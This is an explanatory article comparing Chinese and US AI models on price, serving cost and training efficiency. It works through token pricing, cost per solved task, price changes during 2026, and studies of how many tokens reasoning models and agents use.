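# The cost and efficiency of Chinese and US AI models compared

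## Three meanings of "efficient" and where the claim began

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and companies in the United States and China build most of the leading ones. Since early 2025, journalists, investors and software buyers have often described the Chinese models as far cheaper and more efficient than the US ones. In July 2026, Gordon (2026) still called them "competitive with U.S. models on capability and far superior on price" in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "cheap" and "efficient" mean, and people who repeat it use these words in several different ways.

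A model counts as Chinese or US according to where its developer is based, so a Chinese model running in a data centre in Virginia is still Chinese. Four Chinese developers matter most to the comparison. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory backed by a hedge fund, makes the DeepSeek models. Moonshot AI in Beijing makes Kimi, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes GLM, and the internet company Alibaba makes Qwen. Among US developers, OpenAI makes GPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok.

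### How the claim began

DeepSeek released its V3 model in the last week of December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) named two separate goals, "efficient inference and cost-effective training". (Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.) The training goal caught people's attention. In a post reprinted by Maginative, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said DeepSeek had trained a frontier model, one near the highest ability then available, on "a joke of a budget" of about $6 million. That sum covered only the final training run, not the research and trial runs before it. DeepSeek stated this openly, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned early on that the public thought the figure covered more than that.

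On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", then OpenAI's well-known model of the same kind, and let anyone download R1 and use it commercially. R1's list price for output was under 4% of o1's, according to figures compared by VentureBeat. Within a month, DeepSeek had therefore given the public striking numbers for both training and price.

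The stock market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips, closed down 16.86% and lost $589 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) also reported falls of more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and more than 15% in the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC, and NBC DFW listed Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer among the companies that lost at least 8.7%. Investors had begun to doubt whether US companies needed to spend such huge sums on data centres. The US had restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, and if a laboratory under those limits could match OpenAI, perhaps the US companies were buying far too many chips.

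Nvidia replied publicly that R1 was "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means getting better answers by doing more computing when the model answers. That reply concerned the cost of running a model, while the sell-off was largely about the cost of training one. Share prices also reflect investors' fears, so they are a poor measure of engineering. Still, the belief that Chinese laboratories achieve more with fewer resources dates from that week, and it has lasted. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia again lost almost $600 billion in value, by Gordon's account.

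### Cheap to buy, cheap to run, cheap to train

The belief conflates three claims. The first is that customers pay a low price for the model's output. The second is about serving cost, which is what the provider spends on chips, electricity and buildings to produce that output. The third is about training, where the useful measure is algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from each unit of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) thanks to better methods and data.

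Any one of these can hold without the other two. Imagine an ordinary laboratory that trains a model with 100 units of compute, spends $8 to generate a million words and sells them for $10. Now imagine three rivals with models of exactly the same ability:

- Laboratory A has the same training and serving costs but sells at $2, losing $6 on every million words in the hope of winning customers. Its model is cheap to buy and nothing else.
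- Laboratory B used the same 100 units to train a compact model that costs $1 to serve, and charges $10 because customers will pay it. Its model is cheap to run.
- Laboratory C found a better training method and needed only 10 units, but the result is a bulky model that costs $8 to serve and sells for $10. Its model is cheap to train.

The explanations given for low Chinese prices differ in the same way. Gordon reports that Chinese companies accept thin profit margins to gain market share, as laboratory A does. He also points to cheaper electricity and cheaper local chips, which lower the cost of serving a model without any improvement in its design. Finally, he suggests that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese engineers to do more with fewer of them, which is the only one of the three explanations that concerns efficiency in the engineer's sense.

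People merge the claims partly because some design choices help with more than one. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text (37 billion of its 671 billion parameters), and this reduces the computing needed for both training and use. People also merge them because price is the only one of the three that everyone can look up. Companies mostly keep serving costs and training budgets secret, so people infer them from the price, which is weak evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the production of text from energy, compared list prices from late April 2026 and found US output prices roughly 3 to 30 times higher than Chinese ones. The gap appeared across at least four Chinese and three US vendors, too many for one company's pricing strategy to explain. But the paper notes that subsidies, quality, speed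 of service and exchange rates may all contribute besides infrastructure, and it does not estimate how much each one matters.

### Tokens and the three prices

Providers bill by the token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes, and a million tokens come to roughly 750,000 words. A list price is the charge for a million of them, and there are normally three:

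- the input price, for text the customer sends;
- the cached-input price, for text the provider has already processed and receives again;
- the output price, for text the model writes, usually the highest of the three.

The cached rate matters because much of the paid work that models now do is agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, running programs or searches in between. Each step sends the whole history so far back to the model, so most of the input is text it has already received. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed cached tokens at about a thirtieth of the price of fresh ones, so a comparison that ignores caching can badly misstate the cost of a long task.

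Reasoning models such as R1 generate working, often called thinking tokens, before the visible answer. Customers pay for it as output even when the provider hides it, as Moon (2026) explains in *The Price of Thinking*. The tendency to write at length came from training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct answers, with no limits on how it reached them. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, and its score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 did more than any other model to make Chinese AI famous for being cheap, but the price per token is least useful for predicting the final bill with reasoning models like R1.

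Most providers now let the customer control how much of this working a model does through a setting called reasoning effort, which typically runs from none through low, medium and high to max. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different settings on the same tasks. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on a set of software-repair tasks, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the second-highest setting, partly because the working was longer and partly because the agent took about twice as many steps and reread its history at each one. Switching the working off did not reliably save money. With effort at none, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls as at low effort and cost 4.6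 times as much.

The cost of GPT-5.6 therefore depends on the effort setting. Moon found that when a customer doesn't specify an effort level, the GPT-5.6 models default to medium and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 defaults to high, so a tester who runs every model at its default is unintentionally comparing different settings.

Who sets the price also differs between the two countries. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, while the leading US models are closed. The developer of a closed model controls its price, whereas each company that hosts an open-weight model can set its own. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays only for "GPUs and energy", as Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement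 company Larridin put it to Gordon. Anthropic's prices also have to cover its research. Some of the apparent gap between China and the United States is therefore a gap between open and closed models.

### From price to cost per solved task

The cost of one attempt at a task is simple arithmetic once the token counts are known:

**cost per task = sum over token types of (price × tokens used)**

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with two token types, input and output, and compares it to hiring by the hour, where a worker with a higher rate who finishes sooner may charge less overall. In about a fifth of the paper's comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total.

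Attempts also fail, and the customer pays for the failures. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, handle this by dividing by the success rate:

**cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

On average, a model with a 50% chance of success needs two attempts, and one with a 25% chance needs four.

In a hypothetical comparison, every type of token costs one sixth as much with model Y as with model X, but model Y uses four times as many tokens.

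| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input (price per million × tokens) | $3.00 × 40,000 = $0.12 | $0.50 × 160,000 = $0.08 |
| Cached input | $0.30 × 400,000 = $0.12 | $0.05 × 1,600,000 = $0.08 |
| Output | $12.00 × 30,000 = $0.36 | $2.00 × 120,000 = $0.24 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per solved task | $0.67 | $0.67 |

Y's sixfold price advantage amounts to a saving of one third per attempt and no saving per solved task. Both of Y's handicaps are plausible, and a price list wouldn't show either of them.

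Dividing by the success rate rests on two assumptions, and both tend to make the less reliable model look better than it is. The first is that attempts are independent, so a task that failed once has the same chance of success the next time. If Y instead always solves the same six tasks in ten and never the other four, no number of retries will finish those four, and the buyer ends up taking them to X anyway. Erol and colleagues define their measure separately for each problem, so the cost is infinite when the chance of success is zero, which an average over a whole benchmark doesn't show.

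The formula also assumes that spotting failures is free. That is nearly true for code with good automatic tests, but not for a legal memo. If checking each attempt takes $5 worth of a person's time, the cost per solved task is $6.22 with model X and $9.00 with model Y, and token prices barely affect the result. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out checking costs.

### Why quality has to be equal

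A worse weakness of cost per solved task is that it can rank random guessing above real models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so its cost per correct answer is four times the cost of a guess. In the same paper, Erol and colleagues set up a small Llama model to guess this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It "solved" them at about $0.0002 each. The best real model came out at $8.07, which includes the fee of a human expert wherever hiring one was cheaper. By this measure the guesser is better by a factor of tens of thousands, even though its answers are useless.

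The remedy is to compare costs only between models of equal quality. One way is to plot each model's score against its cost per task and find the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. The idea comes from economics, where Michael Farrell proposed in 1957 to judge producers by how close their costs are to the lowest cost at which anyone can make the same output.

Moon's results for three US models on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME show how the frontier works, with each model at its default effort. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 93% correctly at $0.023 a question. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 91% correctly at $0.070, so on this test it is less accurate and more expensive than Terra, which puts it off the frontier. Claude Fable 5 answered every question correctly at $0.216. It costs nine times as much as Terra but stays on the frontier because no cheaper model matched its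 score. Thirty questions are too few to settle a two-point difference in accuracy, so the ranking of Terra and Sonnet 5 rests mainly on cost. It would be a mistake to call Terra "nine times more efficient" than Fable 5, because Fable 5 also scored higher.

Comparing models of equal quality often means comparing models released at different times, because Chinese models have usually reached a given level of ability later than US ones. This delay is called the capability lag. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the leading US model's score was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen months.

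Erol and colleagues estimated that between May 2024 and February 2025 the lowest available cost of a correct answer halved about every seven months on AIME problems, and every two and a half months on an easier set of mathematics problems. If a Chinese model matches a seven-month-old US model at half the cost, the saving may therefore reflect only the general fall in costs. A better comparison is with the cheapest US model of equal ability on sale the same day, which may be newer and smaller than the well-known model it matched.

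## List prices per token

By December 2026, Chinese and US list prices overlapped. Some Chinese models still cost far less per token than most US ones. But Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same headline price as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI's cheapest model cost less than DeepSeek's cheapest for uncached input and for output. The gap narrowed during the year because Chinese developers raised their prices while US developers cut theirs.

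### Prices in late 2026

Most of the US prices below come from the developers' own pages: OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an OpenAI help page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google's price page. The Gemini 4 Argon price comes from Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). DeepSeek publishes the V4 Pro rates. The other Chinese prices come from *Model pricing*, the price list of Tencent Cloud, a Chinese company that resells the models.

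The last column gives the calculated cost of the hypothetical job from the previous section, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens as model X (40,000 of fresh input, 400,000 of cached input and 30,000 of output). It leaves out the extra fees that some developers charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Sample job | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
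| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.46 | 4 Nov |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.29 | 4 Nov |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.19 | 8 Sept |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.095 | 8 Sept |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.050 | 4 Nov |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.025 | 4 Nov |
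| **US** | | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1.68 | 21 Nov |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.60 | Nov |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.84 | 4 Oct |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.84 | scheduled from 1 Dec |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.46 | 4 Oct |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.42 | 21 Nov |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.21 | Nov |
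| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $0.17 | Oct |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.023 | Nov |

No Chinese model is priced close to the most expensive US models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose output prices are four times Kimi's and about ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Among mid-priced models, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol for fresh input and output but twice as much for cached input, so the sample job costs slightly more on Kimi. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the job costs less than half as much as on Sol at peak hours and less than a quarter as much off-peak. Among the cheapest models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost almost the same when Flash is off-peak.

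DeepSeek's peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, which is evening or night in the United States. A US office that sends requests during its working day therefore pays the lower rate.

List prices show what a buyer pays per token before discounts, not the seller's cost or the bill for a finished task. Anthropic halves its prices for batch work, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, while Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batch work at 60% of the standard rate. At batch rates, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output costs $6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's costs $5.

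### Chinese developers raised their prices

Moonshot AI charged $0.95 for fresh input and $4 for output on Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, according to a developer's post that copied the rates from the company's page (Super Jarvis, 2026, *Kimi K2.6 Pricing*). The older K2.5 cost $0.60 and $3. Kimi K3 launched in July at $3 and $15, nearly four times the K2.6 output price. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October at $2 and $10. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this matched the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Sol, and was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

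Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with more training, so producing a token should take about as much computing as before. To cut the price in October, Moonshot either found a cheaper way to run the model or accepted a lower margin, and the price doesn't show which. Even after the cut, Moonshot's best model cost two and a half times as much per output token as its best model had in April. The company also plans to retire the cheaper K2 models by the end of December.

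Z.ai has also charged more for newer models. In May 2026, its *Pricing* page listed output at $2.20 for GLM-4.7, $3.20 for GLM-5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3 has kept the $4.40 price.

DeepSeek's prices fell sharply and then rose again. The table shows what it charged for V4 Pro.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list price, April 2026 | $1.74 | $0.145 | $3.48 |
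| After the cuts of April and May | $0.435 | $0.003625 | $0.87 |
| From 16 August, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |

The 75% cut began in late April as a promotion due to end on 5 May. DeepSeek also permanently cut the cached rate on all its models by 90%, according to Parameter (2026). Together, the two cuts reduced the cached rate to a fortieth of its original level. A copy of DeepSeek's price table in *Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise* shows that the company extended the promotion to 31 May. Shortly before the promotion ended, DeepSeek announced that the lower price would be permanent, according to *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts* (Cheng, 2026). DeepSeek's product page lists the reduced rates with no end date.

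DeepSeek raised its permanent price in August, after less than three months. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the increase a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. The 1,100% in the headline matches the cached rate, which rose about twelvefold. Output rose 4.6-fold at peak hours and fresh input threefold. Fresh input was still below its original April price, and peak output was only 14% above its own, so most of the increase reversed the spring discount.

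Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that Tencent Cloud had already raised its prices twice in 2026 and Zhipu (Z.ai) three times, and attributed the increases to cost pressures across the Chinese industry. DeepSeek doubled its rate during Chinese office hours, which suggests that it was also short of capacity, since a company with idle chips has little reason to discourage customers at its busiest time.

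### US developers cut theirs

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. It cut GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12, and left the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30. On 21 August, it introduced a promotional price of $4 and $20 for Sol, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's forum. GPT-6 Sol followed in September at $2 and $10. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, described this as a 50% discount on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is correct relative to the promotional price, but the output price was two thirds lower than the original $30. GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week after GPT-6 Sol, kept the same input and output prices and halved the cached rate to $0.10.

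Anthropic had started cutting prices earlier. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25, and Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026, but eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026) found that it still cost $2 and $10 on 8 September. In November, Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 at a 20% lower price.

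Some of the low US prices are temporary. Morph lists Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 until 30 November and at twice those prices from 1 December. Google's page lists the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash as doubling on 1 January 2027.

In late May, output from Anthropic's Opus models cost about 29 times as much as output from DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the latest prices, it costs five times as much at peak hours and ten times as much off-peak. The gap narrowed mainly because DeepSeek raised its prices.

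### Did Chinese competition force the US cuts?

*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) points to OpenAI's July price cuts and Anthropic's abandoned price increase. It compares GLM-5.2's output price of $4.40 with Sonnet 5's $10, and describes a Los Angeles entrepreneur who moved some coding work from Claude to GLM. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

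The pattern of the July cuts gives this account some support. OpenAI cut deepest on Luna, its cheapest model, where buyers who care mainly about price would be most tempted by a Chinese alternative. Before the cuts, Luna's output cost 21 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash's, which was then $0.28. Afterwards it cost about four times as much.

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI instead credited more efficient models and serving systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. A saving of that size could pay for Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI also credited "years of improvements", but it must already have had most of those when it launched Luna three weeks earlier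 at five times the price. I think it's more likely that Luna's launch price left a wide margin and OpenAI decided to give much of it up. Lower costs made that affordable but don't explain why the cut came so soon after launch.

Rivalry among US companies fits the later cuts better. Sonnet 5 was already selling at $2 and $10 when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at the same price. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon was also the same. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, only came down to that price in late October, so it may have been following the US companies. At the top of the range, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50, and their successors both cost $8 and $40. No Chinese developer charges close to those prices. In its July announcement, OpenAI also compared Luna's cost with that of Anthropic's Fable 5.

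The timing also counts against Chinese competition as the only cause. DeepSeek's price increase on 16 August should have relieved some of the pressure, yet OpenAI started its promotion on Sol five days later and halved the price again within about a month. This isn't decisive, because Kimi, GLM and Qwen were still competing. Sonnet 5's cancelled price increase is consistent with either explanation. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, but Terra's input price had also just dropped to $2, and any increase would have put Sonnet's price above Terra's.

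Chinese models probably helped bring down prices for the cheapest US models. The evidence that they forced the price cuts on more expensive US models is weak.

### Why "170 times cheaper" misleads

People still cite large price ratios. In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, Yang (2026) compared DeepSeek V3.2's price of $0.42 per million output tokens with $75 for Claude Opus, and concluded that DeepSeek cost "more than 170 times less". The arithmetic is right, but most of the ratio does not hold up under closer inspection.

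Opus 4.6 cost $25, as Puter's *Claude API Pricing* shows, not the $75 given in Yang's footnote. The $75 rate applied to Opus 4.1 and earlier versions. Using the correct price lowers the ratio to 60.

The comparison also covers only output prices, where the gap was widest. The sample job would cost about $0.046 on V3.2 at the rates Tencent Cloud charges in its Guangzhou region, where output costs the same $0.42. On Opus 4.6 it would cost $1.15, about 25 times as much.

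Opus was the most expensive model in Anthropic's standard range. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest, would cost $0.23 for the same job, five times as much as V3.2. That is still a large difference, but whether V3.2 is a bargain depends on how well each model does the work. Yang's own article describes complex reasoning and output quality as weaknesses of Chinese models, which makes Opus an odd choice for the comparison.

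The price of cached input can change which model is cheaper. GLM-5.3's output costs less than half as much as GPT-6.2 Sol's, but its cached input costs 2.6 times as much. For a job with the same amounts of fresh input and output as the sample job, GLM is cheaper up to about 1.2 million reread cached tokens, and Sol is cheaper above that. A long agent task can easily exceed that number.

The amount of text in a token varies between models because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer it has used since Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than its earlier one. In the worst case, text that cost $25 to generate with Opus 4.6 would cost $27 with Opus 5.5, although the list price fell from $25 to $20.

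### Other companies selling the same model

Rival hosts limit what the developer of an open-weight model can charge for it. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine sellers of that model, including DeepSeek. During peak hours, DeepSeek and four others charge $1.20 for output, and the other four charge between $0.42 and $0.96. Most of these sellers charge one price all day, so a fairer comparison includes DeepSeek's off-peak rate of $0.60. Only two sellers charge less than that, and one of them, DeepInfra, is running a 30% promotion to do so.

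Doubleword, a host that specialises in batch work, undercuts the usual list price for some Chinese models but not others. Its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the July version of V4 Flash at $0.18 per million output tokens, less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price, and its *GLM-5.2* lists that model at about a third below the usual price. But its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists V4 Pro at DeepSeek's full peak price, with cached input at three times DeepSeek's rate. Its *Kimi K3* gives the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

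Closed models don't face this kind of price competition between sellers. Amazon resells GPT-6 Astra, but CloudPrice's *GPT-6 Astra* shows that it charges either the same $10 and $50 as OpenAI or 10% more. A customer who dislikes the price has to change models, whereas a DeepSeek customer can switch to another seller of the same model. After DeepSeek's August increase, for example, Tencent Cloud was still selling the original V4 Flash at the old price of $0.14 and $0.28. Developers of open models do get a short head start over other sellers. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

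Hosts' prices are also some of the best public evidence about serving costs. Few hosts can sell at a loss for long, so a host's price is a rough upper limit on its serving costs. If Doubleword covers its costs at $0.18, then DeepSeek's peak price for V4 Flash is several times what an efficient host needs to charge, and the computing cost of each token can't by itself explain the August increase. A shortage of chips or a desire for profit would explain it better.

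Prices are weaker evidence of serving costs when no other host undercuts the developer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its $15 price may be close to the cost of serving it, or too few companies may be able to run a model that large for competition to lower the price. Hosts can also run promotions. Some save money by storing the model's parameters in a less precise format, as Doubleword does with GLM-5.2, so the cheapest offer isn't always for exactly the same product.

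## Studies of how many tokens models use

A low price per token doesn't save money if the model uses enough extra tokens to offset it. By mid-2025, there were complaints that open-weight models produced far more text than closed models before reaching an answer. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these complaints also cast doubt on China's price advantage.

### The Nous Research study

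In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a study from the summer of 2025, the company gave a range of open and closed reasoning models three kinds of question:

- five knowledge questions with very short answers, such as the capital of Australia;
- six maths problems, four of them from the AIME competition and two made by changing a detail in one of those four;
- eight logic puzzles, mostly versions of the Monty Hall problem and of a puzzle about four people crossing a bridge with one torch.

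Nous Research counted billed completion tokens, which cover both the thinking and the answer, because closed models usually show only a summary of their thinking. It asked each model every question five times, with reasoning effort set to high. For each question, it divided the model's count by that of the closed models that used the fewest tokens. Otherwise, the maths problems, which can take thousands of tokens, would have affected the average far more than the knowledge questions.

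Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on knowledge questions, which require no reasoning. Most open models used about four times as many tokens on these questions as the most economical closed models, and the least efficient used up to ten times as many. On maths and logic questions, open models used less than twice as many tokens on average.

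The clearest example is an easy competition problem about apples on six trees. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens on it, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268. In Nous Research's published transcripts, both models reached the correct answer, 220. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result briefly. R1-0528 wrote in full sentences, repeated its equations and continued for about 30 lines after reaching the answer.

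Nineteen questions are too few to rank models reliably, and the study compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with US ones. The Magistral models from Mistral, a French company, used the most tokens. Before gpt-oss, the most token-efficient open model came from Nvidia. Both models compared on the apple problem, including gpt-oss, have open weights, so openness can't explain the difference between them.

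### How extra tokens cancel a discount

Customers care about the cost of each successfully completed task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. Suppose a Chinese model's output costs a sixth as much per token as a US model's. If the Chinese model needs 1.5 times as many tokens for each success, the customer pays a quarter as much. At four times as many tokens, the customer pays a third less, at six times the same amount, and at ten times two thirds more.

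Failed attempts make the discount disappear sooner. Ignoring input, the two models cost the same per success when:

**token ratio = price ratio × (success rate of the cheaper model ÷ success rate of the other)**

This is how model Y lost its sixfold price advantage over model X in the earlier example. It used four times as many tokens as X and succeeded two thirds as often.

Heavy token use can cancel out a lower price per token, but whether it does depends on how many more tokens a model uses and how much lower its price is. Nous Research found that, at July 2025 prices, closed models often used few enough tokens on the knowledge questions to make up for their higher prices. On maths and logic, the models with higher prices per token mostly still cost more, apart from a few very concise ones such as OpenAI's o4-mini. Few customers pay for a reasoning model to answer simple factual questions,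 so the maths and logic results are a better guide to real bills.

### Token counts on single questions in 2026

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, later updated to cover the models of spring 2026. It measures accuracy and output tokens on 200 questions in maths, coding and science for 37 combinations of model and effort setting. The table shows some of the results.

| Model (effort) | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
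|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 80.0% | 72,626 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0% | 42,243 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.5% | 26,178 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | 59,641 |
| **US** | | |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 90.0% | 13,271 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 |
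| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 3,263 |

Du and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to reach about the same accuracy. That ratio is too high to use as a general estimate, for three reasons.

The comparison is between DeepSeek at maximum effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort. The ratio falls to about six when DeepSeek is compared with GPT-5.5 at its highest tested setting, although GPT-5.5 was also more accurate.

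GPT-5.4's counts also look unreliable. On maths, it averaged 4,646 tokens at low effort, 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, although higher effort should use more tokens. GPT-5.5's counts do rise with effort.

Finally, the researchers selected the test's questions from a larger pool, keeping those of moderate difficulty on which models' token use varied most. This makes differences between models easy to see but exaggerates them compared with ordinary work.

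Even so, each of the eight Chinese entries that scored above 60% averaged more than 26,000 tokens, while all but one of the ten US entries above 60% averaged fewer than 14,000. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in how models split text into tokens can't explain the gap, because the main tokenizers produced counts within 10% of each other on the same text.

Despite V4 Flash's long answers, its output for the whole test cost half as much as GPT-5.4's at the prices of the time, because DeepSeek charged so little per token. But at DeepSeek's current peak price for V4.1 Flash, the same number of tokens would cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4's output did.

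A model's token count depends heavily on how the tester sets up the model. Chen and colleagues turned on full reasoning for eight models and added up the thinking tokens over nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million, GPT-5.2 used 34 million, and Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 92 million each. Another US model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used the most, at 209 million. But in OckBench, Gemini 3 Flash used 1,615 tokens a question, among the fewest of any model, and Opus 4.6 used among the most of the US models. Kimi used far more tokens than OpenAI's models in both studies.

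### Agents use tokens differently

An agent's cost depends on more than the length of its thinking, because the model processes the history again at every turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the input.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that the small Chinese model used 9.74 billion input tokens and 124 million output tokens on the tests in the company's Intelligence Index, or about 79 input tokens for each output token. Even if every input token had received the model's 80% cache discount, the input would have cost nearly five times as much as the output.

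Chen and colleagues added agent tasks to the benchmarks when they revised their paper in May 2026. The model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons, up from about a fifth before the revision. On the same query, one model could take ten times as many turns as another.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and was the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder also used a lot of tokens.

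The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 problems that all of them solved, so harder problems don't explain the gap. The gap grew on the 100 problems that none of them solved, where GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens and Kimi K2 used about two million, so Kimi K2 was much slower to stop. Around half of the file operations by the models that used more tokens, including Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated an operation on the same file. Neither Kimi K2 nor Qwen3-Coder was a reasoning model, so their extra tokens came from redundant steps and not from long thinking.

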